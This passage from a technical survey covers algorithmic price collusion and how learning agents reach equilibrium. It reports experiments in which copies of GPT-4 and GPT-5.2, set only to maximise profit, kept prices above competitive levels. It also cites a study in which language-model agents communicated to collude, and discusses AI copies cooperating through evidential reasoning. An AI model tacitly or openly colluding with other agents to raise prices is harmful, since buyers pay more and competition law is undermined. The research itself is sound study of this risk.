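Critics also questioned whether collusion explains the high prices. A Q-learning program updates only the entry for the price it has just charged, so it may keep a high price because it has never learned that a lower one would earn more. In 2023, Calvano and colleagues called high prices "genuine" collusion if punishment sustains them and "spurious" if the programs have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. The same year, Abada and Lambin attributed seemingly collusive outcomes to imperfect exploration.

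*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that spurious collusion can arise and then last forever. In its model, sellers' programs explore for a fixed number of rounds and afterwards always charge the price with the highest estimated value. They stay at a high price if, when exploration ends, that price has the highest estimate in the states that matter and no other price has an estimate above the value of charging the high price forever. Both conditions concern the programs' estimates, so they can hold even when undercutting would be very profitable.

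The standard Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this happens if "cooperate" means a high price and "defect" a low one. Both sellers start with every estimate at zero, a step size of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. While exploring, they choose each price with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is their estimate for that price. Suppose both happen to charge the high price in the first two rounds. Their estimate for charging it again is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while the estimate for undercutting is still zero. Each therefore repeats the high price with probability 0.82. If both do, the estimate rises to 2.9 and the probability to 0.95.

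The chance that both algorithms charge the high price for all 20 rounds of exploration is about 3.6%. If they do, they charge it forever, because they have never received the payoff of 5 from undercutting and have stopped experimenting. They can settle on the low price in the same way, but the chance that both charge it for all 20 rounds is about 0.3%, because its smaller profit reinforces it more slowly.

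These figures count only one path to the high price, though others can also lead there. Chica and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind, but it shrinks quickly as the number of available prices grows. With two sellers and 15 prices, the bound is at most 1 in 50,000. It shows that lock-in is possible but gives little information about how often it happens.

Lock-in also can't explain every experiment. Chica and colleagues point out that after long exploration, programs have revised their estimates of the payoff from undercutting many times. If those estimates are still low, rivals have probably punished undercutting. The researchers also show that a program's learned table can encode permanent punishment, a gradual return to high prices, or no punishment. As long as no program deviates, all three produce the same steady high price.

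Forcing one seller to cut its price can reveal the difference, but a single trial may mislead. In the example above, the sellers have learned nothing about how to respond to a price cut, so all their estimates for that situation are zero and each picks a price at random. Half the time, the rival would pick a low price that looks like retaliation, so a tester would have to restart the programs from the same point and repeat the cut many times.

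Other results support the view that exploration matters. Abada and others found no collusion among Q-learning programs that explored enough. Asker and others found that programs can keep prices near the monopoly level when they update their profit estimate only for the price they charged, but set competitive prices when they also calculate what other prices would have earned.

Exploration can also fail because the sellers use the same software. A program called UCB (upper confidence bound) always chooses the price with the highest plausible estimate of profit, with no randomness, so two identical copies can try the same prices at the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their data would then include only rounds in which both chose the high price and earned 3 each, or both chose the low price and earned 1 each. Both copies would therefore estimate that the high price earns more.

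### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes high prices that come from neither punishment nor a mistake, the two causes assumed in the debate so far. In its model, each of two sellers makes a single move, which is to choose an algorithm. The algorithms then play many rounds, and each seller's payoff is its total profit. A pair of algorithms is in equilibrium if neither seller could gain by switching to any other algorithm, except by an amount per round that becomes negligible as play continues.

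The first seller's algorithm has no *swap regret*, a stricter standard than ordinary regret. Instead of the best single action, the benchmark is the best rule of the form "whenever you chose this action, choose that one instead":

S(T) = max_σ Σₜ uₜ(σ(aₜ)) − Σₜ uₜ(aₜ),

where σ assigns a replacement to every action, possibly the action itself. A no-swap-regret rule drives S(T)/T to zero whatever the opponents do.

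The difference matters in the earlier coordination game, where two players always matched but always refused a bonus of 0.1. Neither had any ordinary regret. But if a player had replaced "left without bonus" with "left with bonus", and done the same for right, it would have earned 110 over 100 rounds instead of 100, so its swap regret is 10.

No-swap-regret rules seem safe for a regulator to permit, because a seller can use them to pursue profit competently and earlier researchers had proved that prices become competitive when both sellers use them. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues asked what happens when only one seller uses such a rule.

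In the main model, production costs nothing and one customer buys from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1. With prices in steps of 0.01, no equilibrium of the one-shot game has a price above 0.02, because a seller could then earn more by undercutting the other.

Suppose the second seller ignores its rival and draws a price at random between 0 and 1 every round. If the first seller charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, so a learning algorithm will settle there and earn 0.25. The second seller makes the sale whenever its random price is below 0.5, and earns 0.125. The customer pays 0.375 on average, almost 19 times the highest competitive price.

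The first seller doesn't undercut further because its rival often charges high prices. A lower price would win it a few more sales but earn it less on all the others. The first seller's high price also lets the second seller make sales at prices well above zero. The second seller's prices don't depend on what the first seller does, so they can't be a threat.

The second seller can do better with a different distribution. If prices can take any value up to 1, the best one follows from a short calculation. Suppose the second seller charges more than p with probability a/p, for every p between a and 1, and charges exactly 1 with probability a. The first seller then earns p × a/p = a at any price in that range. By charging 1 slightly more often, the second seller can tip this balance so that the first seller's best price is just below 1. The second seller then makes the sale whenever it charges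 less than that, and earns

∫ₐ¹ p(a/p²) dp = a ln(1/a).

This is largest at a = 1/e, where each seller earns 1/e (about 0.37) and the average price is 2/e (about 0.74). Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found almost the same values numerically for up to 200 possible prices, though they have no exact formula for that case.

Neither seller wants to replace its algorithm. The first seller faces a fixed distribution of prices, so it can do no better than charge its best price every round, and its algorithm does so in all but a vanishing share of rounds. For the second seller, the researchers rely on a 2019 theorem that no strategy earns more on average against a no-swap-regret rule than the best fixed distribution.

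Prices also rise under much weaker conditions. If the first seller uses any no-regret rule and the second earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, the average price stays above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however small the price increments are. The first seller also profits. If the second seller averages c a round, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of rounds. The first seller could have earned c²/8 a round by always charging c/2, so a no-regret rule must earn it at least about that much. These guarantees are loose, since the proof for random pricing shows only that the second seller earns at least about 0.01 a round, compared with 0.125 in the calculation above.

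### Do high prices reveal punishment?

In this equilibrium, high prices are not evidence of a threat or a failure to optimize. The effects of a forced price cut would also be hard to interpret. If a tester forced the first seller to cut its price, the second wouldn't react, but if the tester made the second seller charge less for long enough, the first seller's algorithm would learn to charge less too.

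That second reaction could count as a punishment. When the first seller charges 0.98, the second could charge 0.97 and win every sale, earning 0.97 a round instead of 0.37. It doesn't because the first seller would soon learn to undercut it, and prices would fall. The first seller's learning algorithm deters undercutting much as a threat would, so the claim that there are no threats depends on how we define a threat. The algorithm contains no instruction to retaliate and lowers the price only when that raises the seller's profit, but a definition of collusion based on how one seller responds to another might still cover it.

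Two groups of researchers have proposed using swap regret as a sign of collusion. An audit based on this measure would clear the first seller and flag the second, which could have earned about 0.6 more a round by always charging 0.97 against the same prices from its rival. But regret doesn't account for how the rival would have responded. Given how the rival learns, the second seller's algorithm is its best choice, so requiring low swap regret from everyone would make that seller give up profit. Such a rule may be sensible, but companies wouldn't follow it voluntarily.

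### Which pairs of algorithms raise prices

Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, give reasons to worry less. They study bandit algorithms, which learn only from the profit at the price they charged, and consider them more realistic than Q-learning. Mean-based algorithms, such as multiplicative weights, almost never choose an action whose average payoff so far is clearly below another's. The researchers prove that these algorithms reach the equilibrium price or one next to it in several standard versions of Bertrand competition.

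The reason is easiest to see in the model where the cheaper seller takes the whole market. Charging 1 is always worse than charging some lower price, so both sellers stop doing it. The next price down is then the highest anyone charges, so it becomes a bad choice too. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove convergence this way, but with 20 possible prices, their bound on the time required contains the factor 20⁶⁰. Simulations are therefore better evidence about speed. In Bichler and colleagues' simulations, prices quickly reached equilibrium when sellers used different algorithms.

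| First seller's algorithm | Second seller's algorithm | Typical price |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with memory of last prices | The same | Often well above equilibrium |
| UCB | An identical copy | Above equilibrium |
| UCB | A different bandit algorithm | Equilibrium |
| Mean-based | Mean-based | Equilibrium or close to it |
| No swap regret | No swap regret | Equilibrium |
| Any no-regret rule | Fixed distribution chosen for profit | Well above equilibrium |

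Identical UCB copies also had a much weaker effect with more than three sellers. Bichler and colleagues conclude that sustained high prices may be less of a concern when sellers choose their algorithms independently.

However, the last row of the table shows why a seller might not choose a learning algorithm. In the model with prices in steps of 0.01, two learners that reach equilibrium each earn at most about 0.02. If one switches to the best fixed distribution, both earn about 0.36. Mutual learning therefore leads to competitive prices but isn't an equilibrium in the choice of algorithm. A company that tests several pricing policies against a rival's learning software could discover the advantage of switching without intending to collude.

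### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without separate training, which removes one of the main practical objections to the Q-learning experiments. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Each copy received up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, plus the plans and insights it had written for itself in the previous round. The prompt set the goal of the highest long-run profit and did not mention collusion, retaliation or who the competitor was. The models could communicate only through their prices.

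Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above equilibrium, but the first produced higher prices and profits close to the monopoly level. With the second, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit was 28.6, which gives a profit index of 0.55.

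The second prompt added no information the models lacked. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh copies whether undercutting usually sells more, all 20 copies with each prompt said yes. The wording changed what the models paid attention to, much as stories changed their choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Adding an instruction to prefer earlier profits left the index almost unchanged at 0.52, although such an instruction should weaken any incentive to cooperate. The models' plans also mentioned price wars more often.

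In a similar experiment with auctions, pairs of models bid well below the item's value when reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, and almost the full value when reminded that higher bids win more often.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, a more capable model, using the prompt that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, still above equilibrium, and the average profit was 27.2, so the index was 0.43. If both sellers had steadily charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5, so they didn't coordinate perfectly, and prices varied between runs, rounds or sellers in ways that reduced their profits.

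Fish and colleagues also examined why prices stayed high. Of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 models' plans, 239 were about price wars, and most of these expressed a wish to avoid one. To test whether such plans affected prices, they returned to earlier points in the games, replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the equilibrium and monopoly prices. Inserting plans to undercut the competitor lowered prices by 0.038. Both tests also erased the models' written insights, but since prices moved in opposite directions, the erasure alone can't explain the results. These tests are much better evidence that written reasoning affects choices than the reasoning alone would be.

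The evidence of punishment is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how a model's price depended on both sellers' previous prices. With the prompt that produced the highest prices, when one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other then cut its own by only about 0.01, and this response faded by roughly half each round. At the monopoly price, a cut of 0.10 immediately gains a seller about 4.3 in profit, while a response of that size costs it only about 1 in total, so the average response is too small to deter undercutting. The models may react more strongly to large or repeated cuts, but estimates from ordinary play can't show this. They may also keep prices high to avoid a price war, even if their competitor would never start one.

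Real sellers can sometimes communicate by means other than their prices. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which language models used such communication to collude.

### What real markets show

Most legal cases about pricing software have involved people who agreed to fix prices. In *United States v. Topkins*, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and wrote code to carry out the agreement. British investigators found a similar cartel among online poster sellers. In the RealPage case, the US Department of Justice alleged that landlords coordinated rents through software that pooled their private data. None of these cases shows that software learned to collude by itself. Economists worry most about that kind of collusion, but it is the least likely to end up in court because high prices that arise without an agreement are generally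 legal under US law.

The strongest market evidence comes from German petrol stations. A 2024 study by Assad, Clark and colleagues compared stations with and without nearby competitors as pricing software spread. According to Bichler and colleagues' 2025 overview, margins rose by 28% in two-station markets when both stations adopted the software. Margins did not change at stations with no local competitor.

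If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations with a local monopoly should have benefited too. But margins rose only at stations that faced a rival, which suggests that the software weakened competition.

The study does not show how it did so because, as Chica and colleagues note, the researchers couldn't observe what the programs had learned. The programs may have punished price cuts, or they may have stopped exploring before finding that undercutting was profitable. They may not have needed to learn anything, since Brown and MacKay showed in 2023 that even simple automatic pricing rules can raise prices in competitive markets.

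Outsiders also usually can't see which software a station uses. If researchers have to infer adoption from patterns in public prices, they will misclassify some stations and may mistake another change in pricing for new software. Stations also choose when to adopt, and if they tend to do so when local margins are about to rise anyway, a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the software's effect.

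Evidence from other industries is inconclusive for a similar reason. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and others, which found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI had grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster. This doesn't establish that AI raised the markups, because successful firms may be more likely to invest in AI.

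A regulator with access to the software could learn more than an outside researcher. It could get the adoption dates directly, run copies of competing programs against each other, and repeatedly force one to cut its price. It could also replace one program with a different algorithm and see whether prices stay high. To detect the kind of equilibrium that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe, it would need to ask both why the company chose its algorithm and how the algorithm responds to a rival.

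## Equilibrium among agents that predict one another

Most of the learners described so far respond to payoffs they have already received. An agent can also form beliefs about other agents' strategies, predict what those agents will do and choose the plan it expects to earn the most. Such agents provide the strongest support for the classical theory, because under some conditions they provably reach a Nash equilibrium while all are still learning.

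### Learning with a grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players in an infinitely repeated game who know only their own payoffs. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies and updates them by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of strategies that made the observed actions likely. Each maximises its expected discounted payoff given these beliefs. If every player gives positive probability to the strategies the others have actually chosen, the players eventually predict future play accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Kalai and Lehrer call this condition a *grain of truth*.

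Take the standard Prisoner's Dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9. Row thinks that Column either cooperates until somebody defects, with probability g, or always defects. If Row starts by cooperating, it expects a total of 30 against the first strategy and 9 against the second. If it starts by defecting, it expects 14 or 10. Cooperating is better when

30g + 9(1 − g) > 14g + 10(1 − g),

so when g is above 1/17, or about 6%.

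If both players initially assign g a probability of 30%, both cooperate, and after one round each is convinced that the other will continue. If both start at 3%, they always defect. If Row starts at 30% and Column at 3%, Row cooperates in the first round while Column defects, and both defect from then on. In all three cases, each player's true strategy was one of the two that the other considered possible, and play reached an equilibrium. But the initial beliefs determined which one, so the theorem doesn't narrow the wide range of equilibria that the folk theorem allows.

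A very small grain of truth is enough because it limits how long a player can go on predicting badly. If a player gives the true strategy an initial probability w, its beliefs always give the observed history at least w times its true probability. Suppose Column really cooperates with probability 0.8 each round, but Row's beliefs predict 0.5. On average, each such round lowers the logarithm of the ratio between Row's probability for the history and the true one by

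0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.193.

Since the ratio can't fall below w, Row can make errors this large in at most ln(1/w)/0.193 rounds on average. This limit is about 24 rounds if w is 1% and 72 if w is one in a million.

The theorem holds even though Column is also learning, because Row's beliefs are about Column's whole rule for turning histories into actions, including how Column learns. A program can change its behaviour every week while following one fixed rule. But the guarantee no longer applies if Column's owner replaces the program with one that Row had considered impossible.

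The players also don't have to learn what would have happened after moves that nobody made. Two players may cooperate forever because each wrongly believes that the other would never forgive a defection. Their play then matches that of an equilibrium in which neither player would forgive a defection, although their actual strategies may not form an equilibrium.

### Nachbar's objection

John Nachbar argued in 1997 and 2005 that players often can't both hold such beliefs and respond to them as well as possible. Matching Pennies is an example. Suppose both players care only about the current round, and each responds to its beliefs with a definite choice of heads or tails. If both had learned to predict each other, Row would match Column's choice and Column would avoid Row's. Both can't succeed, so at least one keeps predicting wrongly. That player's beliefs must have lacked a grain of truth,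 however many strategies they covered.

Adding the missing strategy isn't enough to fix this, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. If we add Column's strategy to those Row considers possible, Row's best response may change to one that Column gave no weight. Adding that response to Column's beliefs may then change Column's best response, which would leave Row's beliefs incomplete again. The process ends only if the players consider a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. The two strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma example form such a set, but larger sets usually lack this property.

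In 2022 Thomas Norman found a partial way out, which is to require players to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes. It fails in a class that he called MM* games. To identify one, compare two payoffs for each player i:

φᵢ = min over σ₋ᵢ of [max over σᵢ of uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

Φᵢ = max over aᵢ of [min over best responses a₋ᵢ to aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)].

φᵢ is the player's minimum payoff, as in the folk theorem. Φᵢ is the most that the player can guarantee by committing to one action, if the others then choose what is best for themselves. A game is MM* if Φᵢ is below φᵢ for every player.

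| Game | φ for each player | Φ for each player | MM*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 | No |
| Matching Pennies | 0 | −1 | Yes |
| Shapley's three-by-three game | 1/3 | 0 | Yes |

Norman's solution therefore does not cover the two games whose cycles earlier sections examined. In both games, any player does worse by settling on a predictable action than by being unpredictable.

### Reaching equilibrium without special training

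*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) applies this theory to language models that adapt only through in-context learning. Kang calls an agent "reasonably reasoning" if it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and eventually responds almost optimally to them along the path of play.

Language models don't reliably choose the action with the highest expected payoff, and Kang cites experiments in which their choices did not fit the probabilities they had stated. The theory therefore uses a less demanding rule. The agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent at random, according to its current beliefs, and adopts the best response to that hypothesis. If p(g) is the probability of hypothesis g and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this costs the agent at most

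D = 1 − Σ p(g)²,

which is the chance that two separate draws would differ. With two hypotheses at 90% and 10%, D is 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02. As the agent becomes surer of its opponent's strategy, its random draws matter less and less.

Kang's theorem then implies that, for any positive ε, there is almost certainly a time after which play always stays within ε of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game, one in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. The distance between actual and equilibrium play gives little weight to the far future, so differences that appear only after ten rounds add less than 0.001. The theorem doesn't limit how long this convergence takes or predict which equilibrium the agents will approach.

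For agents that draw hypotheses in this way, the guarantee assumes that the game is not MM*. It also assumes that each agent chooses from a finite set of possible opponent strategies that includes the true one, that experience eventually rules out every alternative that would call for different plans, and that the agent carries out the plan it selects.

The assumption about the menu is the hardest to satisfy. The menu has to contain the opponent's complete rule, including how the opponent draws hypotheses and revises its plans, if it also does these things. A simple strategy such as "retaliate for three rounds, then forgive" describes such an opponent only if the opponent behaves that way from the start. Kang avoids Nachbar's contradiction by assuming that suitable menus exist, but the theorem doesn't show how independently built agents would come to have them.

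Whether agents plan ahead also affects the equilibrium they reach. Kang analyses agents that predict only the opponent's next action and choose the best immediate response. Under similar assumptions about their beliefs, these agents reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

Another version of the theorem covers agents that don't know their own payoffs and see only noisy samples of them. Each agent must also have a menu of possible payoff matrices that includes the true one, and must know the form of the noise. If an agent assigns probability α to wrong opponent strategies and δ to wrong payoff matrices, counting only errors that could affect its plans, it loses at most 2α + 4δ. When both are 1%, the loss is at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

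### Experiments with known and hidden payoffs

Kang tested the theory with Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, playing against a copy of itself. The two copies played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Battle of the Sexes and three market-style games. In Promotion, two firms choose between regular prices, promotions and a price war. In Samaritan, a helper decides whether to support someone who may work or shirk. In Lemons, a seller chooses the quality of a product and a buyer decides whether to buy it. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. Kang ran every setting 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

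The model used one of three procedures. In the direct procedure, it chose an action with its usual reasoning switched off. In the one-step procedure, it predicted the opponent's next action before choosing its own. In the planning procedure, it picked the opponent's likely strategy from a menu. Software then simulated several possible replies and selected the one with the highest payoff.

In the first experiment, a pair of actions counted as a success if it matched either a single-round equilibrium or a chosen cooperative plan. All three procedures scored 100% in every game, except that the direct procedure scored 0% in Lemons. The measure was lenient, since both mutual cooperation and mutual defection counted as successes in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

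In the second experiment, only the cooperative plan counted toward the score. The prompt described that plan and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. In every game, the planning procedure scored at least 99.5% and the other two scored 0%.

The third experiment kept this prompt but hid the payoff matrix. After each round, an agent saw only its own payoff, with random noise added. The planning agent considered payoff matrices in which each entry was either correct or wrong by up to two standard deviations of the noise, in steps of half a standard deviation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this gives 9⁴ = 6,561 possible matrices. Learning can be slow. If an entry is wrong by half a standard deviation, it takes about 37 observations of that outcome, on average, before the evidence favours the true value by 100 to 1.

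The table shows how often play followed the cooperative plan.

| Game | Planning, known payoffs | Planning, hidden payoffs | Better of the other two, hidden payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100% | 78.6% | 0% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 99.5% | 72.7% | 15.0% |
| Promotion | 100% | 75.9% | 3.6% |
| Samaritan | 99.5% | 79.1% | 5.0% |
| Lemons | 100% | 75.0% | 10.0% |

By the lenient measure, the planning procedure still scored 100% in four games and 90.5% in Samaritan. So when the agents failed to follow the cooperative plan, their actions usually fitted an equilibrium anyway.

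These results are the strongest recent evidence that classical equilibrium can hold while agents are still learning. With considerable help, a modest language model can sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards and punishments, even while it is learning its own payoffs. The prompt specified which equilibrium both agents should expect, so they did not have to choose one. The menus listed suitable strategies, and software worked out the best reply. Kang describes success in the second experiment as carrying out a cooperative plan given favourable beliefs, which is a weaker claim than reaching equilibrium from any starting point.

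Copies that share a menu are also much more likely than products from rival companies to have a grain of truth about each other. A stronger test would pair different models, give them different menus and suggest no plan. It would also let each model reason freely and choose its own action, which none of the three procedures did. The scaling experiments described earlier give some reason for doubt, because the models' choices depended more on their own last move than on their partner's. An agent working out its partner's strategy should not behave that way.

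### Agents that predict their own actions

Kalai and Lehrer's players form beliefs about other agents but treat their own choices as separate from the world they predict. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Their *embedded* agent considers many possible universes, each containing the agent itself and all the other agents. It uses a single model to predict both its own actions and what it will observe.

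An agent's own choice can be evidence about what others will choose. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of one half to being in a universe where it and its opponent both cooperate, and one half to being in a universe where both defect. If it learned that it was going to cooperate, it would conclude that its opponent would too. This inference is reasonable if the two have something in common, such as the same underlying AI model, or if they have independently arrived at similar ways of solving a problem.

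Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should use such evidence when deciding what to do. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory counts only what the action would bring about. If h is the history, a the agent's action and e what it observes next, the evidential agent plans with the probability

ρ(e | h, a),

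and the causal agent with

ρ(e | h, do(a)),

where do(a) means that the agent sets its action from outside, so the action reveals nothing about which universe it is in. In the example, the evidential agent expects cooperation with probability 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects. The causal agent expects it with probability one half in both cases. Meulemans and colleagues build their agents on the evidential version.

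### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

The disagreement is clearest when an agent plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose the other player matches the agent's choice with probability p, whichever choice it makes. With the standard payoffs, the agent expects 3p from cooperating and 5(1 − p) + p from defecting. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when

3p > 5(1 − p) + p,

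which simplifies to p > 5/7, or about 71%. With an exact copy p is 1, and the agent compares 3 from cooperating with 1 from defecting.

The agent doesn't need to be sure that it faces a copy. Suppose it thinks its opponent is a copy with probability m and otherwise cooperates or defects with equal probability. Then p = m + (1 − m)/2, and cooperation has the higher expected payoff when m is above 3/7, or about 43%.

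A causal decision theorist would reply that the agent's choice doesn't change what its twin does. Whatever the twin does, defecting earns more, just as it does against a stranger, so causal decision theory and ordinary game theory both recommend it. Cooperating would be evidence that the twin cooperates too, but under either theory, that evidence is not a reason to cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues defend cooperation by pointing to the agents' payoffs. Two exact copies in identical situations make the same choice, so evidential reasoners cooperate and earn 3 each, while causal reasoners defect and earn 1 each. A causal theorist can answer that the evidential reasoners were lucky to have twins who cooperated, and that each would have earned 5 by defecting against such a twin.

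Whether that answer works depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine the agent choosing differently. The agent could have earned 5 if we hold the twin's action fixed, but not if we hold fixed that both run the same program, because then the twin would have defected too. Both sides can agree that a designer who writes one program for both players should make it cooperate, since the designer's decision causes both actions. They disagree about what the program should conclude once it is running.

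Meulemans and colleagues give two further reasons for the evidential approach. They cite thought experiments by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which causal reasoning leads to choices that are inconsistent over time. They also note that today's AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions from outside. The second point is a reason to expect AI systems to reason evidentially, but it doesn't show that they should.

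### Subjective and full embedded equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for these agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its behaviour is related to that of others. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the policies are optimal given the actual similarities between the agents.

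For example, suppose two copies have defected against each other for many rounds, and each believes that if it cooperated, the other would have only a 10% chance of cooperating too. Looking only at the current round, each expects 0.3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both keep defecting. This is a subjective embedded equilibrium. It would not be a full one if the copies were in fact so similar that they would have switched together, because each would then have earned 3 by cooperating.

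The main theorem resembles Kalai and Lehrer's. Embedded agents have a grain of truth if each gives positive probability to the true universe, including an accurate description of itself. Agents that meet this condition converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria, but they approach full embedded equilibria only under additional conditions.

The agents must also remain slightly unsure of what they themselves will do. An agent certain that it would defect would give its own cooperation a probability of zero, so it couldn't calculate what its twin would do if the agent cooperated. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent's model gives every possible history and action a positive probability.

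Learning-aware agents can influence one another only if they meet repeatedly, but an embedded agent may cooperate with a twin in a single round, even though the twin never sees its choice.

### From ideal agents to real ones

To avoid the circularity behind Nachbar's objection, Meulemans and colleagues construct an ideal agent that considers every computable universe. It starts from a Solomonoff prior, which gives a universe a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. One version of the agent consults a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the likely output of programs, including programs that consult the same device. Agents that use the oracle can reason about one another while each remains among the possibilities the others consider. The researchers also prove that an alternative exists, a universal predictor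 that can reason about programs that use it.

No computer can run this ideal agent exactly, because finding the shortest program for a universe is uncomputable. An approximation would have to leave out some possibilities, and these might include the other agents it meets.

The Solomonoff prior gives these agents some reason to expect others to resemble them. A universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents of the same complexity, because one program can serve for both. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the prior therefore always creates some statistical dependence between an agent's policy and its environment, but they don't prove that the dependence is strong. The many possible unrelated agents may together outweigh the copies, even if each has little weight. With the standard payoffs, cooperation needs a matching probability above 5/7,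 which a slight dependence won't provide.

Like embedded agents, language models learn to predict sequences that can contain both their own actions and the responses to them. However, Meulemans and colleagues point out that developers usually then train these models by trial and error, using the predictive model only as a starting point. Weis and colleagues trained small predictive agents that are closer to the theory, because they kept using predictions of their own actions to plan. When these agents interacted only with one another, they ended up defecting, so self-prediction alone did not lead similar agents to cooperate in that experiment.

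Copies of a language model are also imperfect twins, because they may have different instructions and histories and usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose an agent knows that it and its copy each cooperate with probability 0.7, and that their random draws are independent. Its own choice then gives it no further evidence about the copy's choice, so even an evidential reasoner should defect.

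Researchers could test whether models reason this way by telling a model how often its opponent's choices have matched its own in the same dilemma. The match rate alone wouldn't show this, because two models that always cooperate would match every time even if neither considered their similarity. But if a model defected when told the rate was 60% and cooperated when told it was 80%, with the same payoffs and no later rounds, that would be good evidence of evidential reasoning.
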